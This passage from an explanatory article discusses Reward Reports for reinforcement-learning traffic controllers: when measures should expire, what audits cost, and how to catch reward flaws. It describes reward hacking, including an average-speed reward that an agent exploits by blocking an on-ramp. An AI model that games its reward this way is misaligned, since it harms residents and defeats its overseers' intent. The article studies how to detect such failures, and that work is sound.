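#### When should a measure expire?

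A Reward Report includes the period when the reward will be in use. The freeway example has a start date but no end date. A fixed end date would force supporters of a measure to justify keeping it, which nobody had to do for level of service.

The example also lists events that should prompt an early review, such as a collision, a new type of vehicle or a gap between predicted and actual behavior. New research should be added to the list. The log ends in June 2021, and Pan and colleagues published the blocked on-ramp result the following year. An agency rewarding average speed would then have had good reason to review its controller.

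### What audits cost and what they miss

Audits take time. Anyone who knows the full reward can do the crash calculation in an afternoon, but Knox and colleagues had to write to the researchers for details of nine of the ten rewards they studied most closely. In the freeway example, three agencies have to meet about every six weeks to discuss a single exit. A city with hundreds of signals could not do that for each one, but it could keep one report for a shared reward and inspect a sample of the junctions.

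Reviews also delay good projects as well as bad ones. San Francisco had to study whether bus and bike lanes would inconvenience drivers. Similarly, a safer signal controller could wait months for approval while the old one stays in use. Small, reversible trials should get a lighter review than a controller for a whole city.

An audit can also become a formality. In the May entry of the freeway log, officials measured the problem and discussed it but took no action. A report is more likely to matter if the agency commits in advance to a response, such as returning to the old controller when diesel traffic at the exit falls by a set amount.

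Failures that nobody imagined are the hardest to catch. The preference check would have exposed the flaw in the average-speed reward, but only if somebody had thought of parking a car on the ramp. Designers can find more cases to check by watching trained agents. When an agent does something odd, they can score the same trip with the odd part removed. If the score falls, the reward probably encourages that behavior.

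This works only for behavior that has already appeared. Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably. That process removes the obvious failures of the agents they tested. But Knox and colleagues suspect that designers then train the final agent for longer, which gives it time to develop new ones. A larger network could also introduce new failures, so designers should repeat the checks on the agent they plan to use.

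Even then, some failures will appear only on real streets, and an agency needs to hear about them from people who have never read the report. The residents near the freeway exit noticed the extra diesel traffic outside their homes without needing to know how the controller worked.
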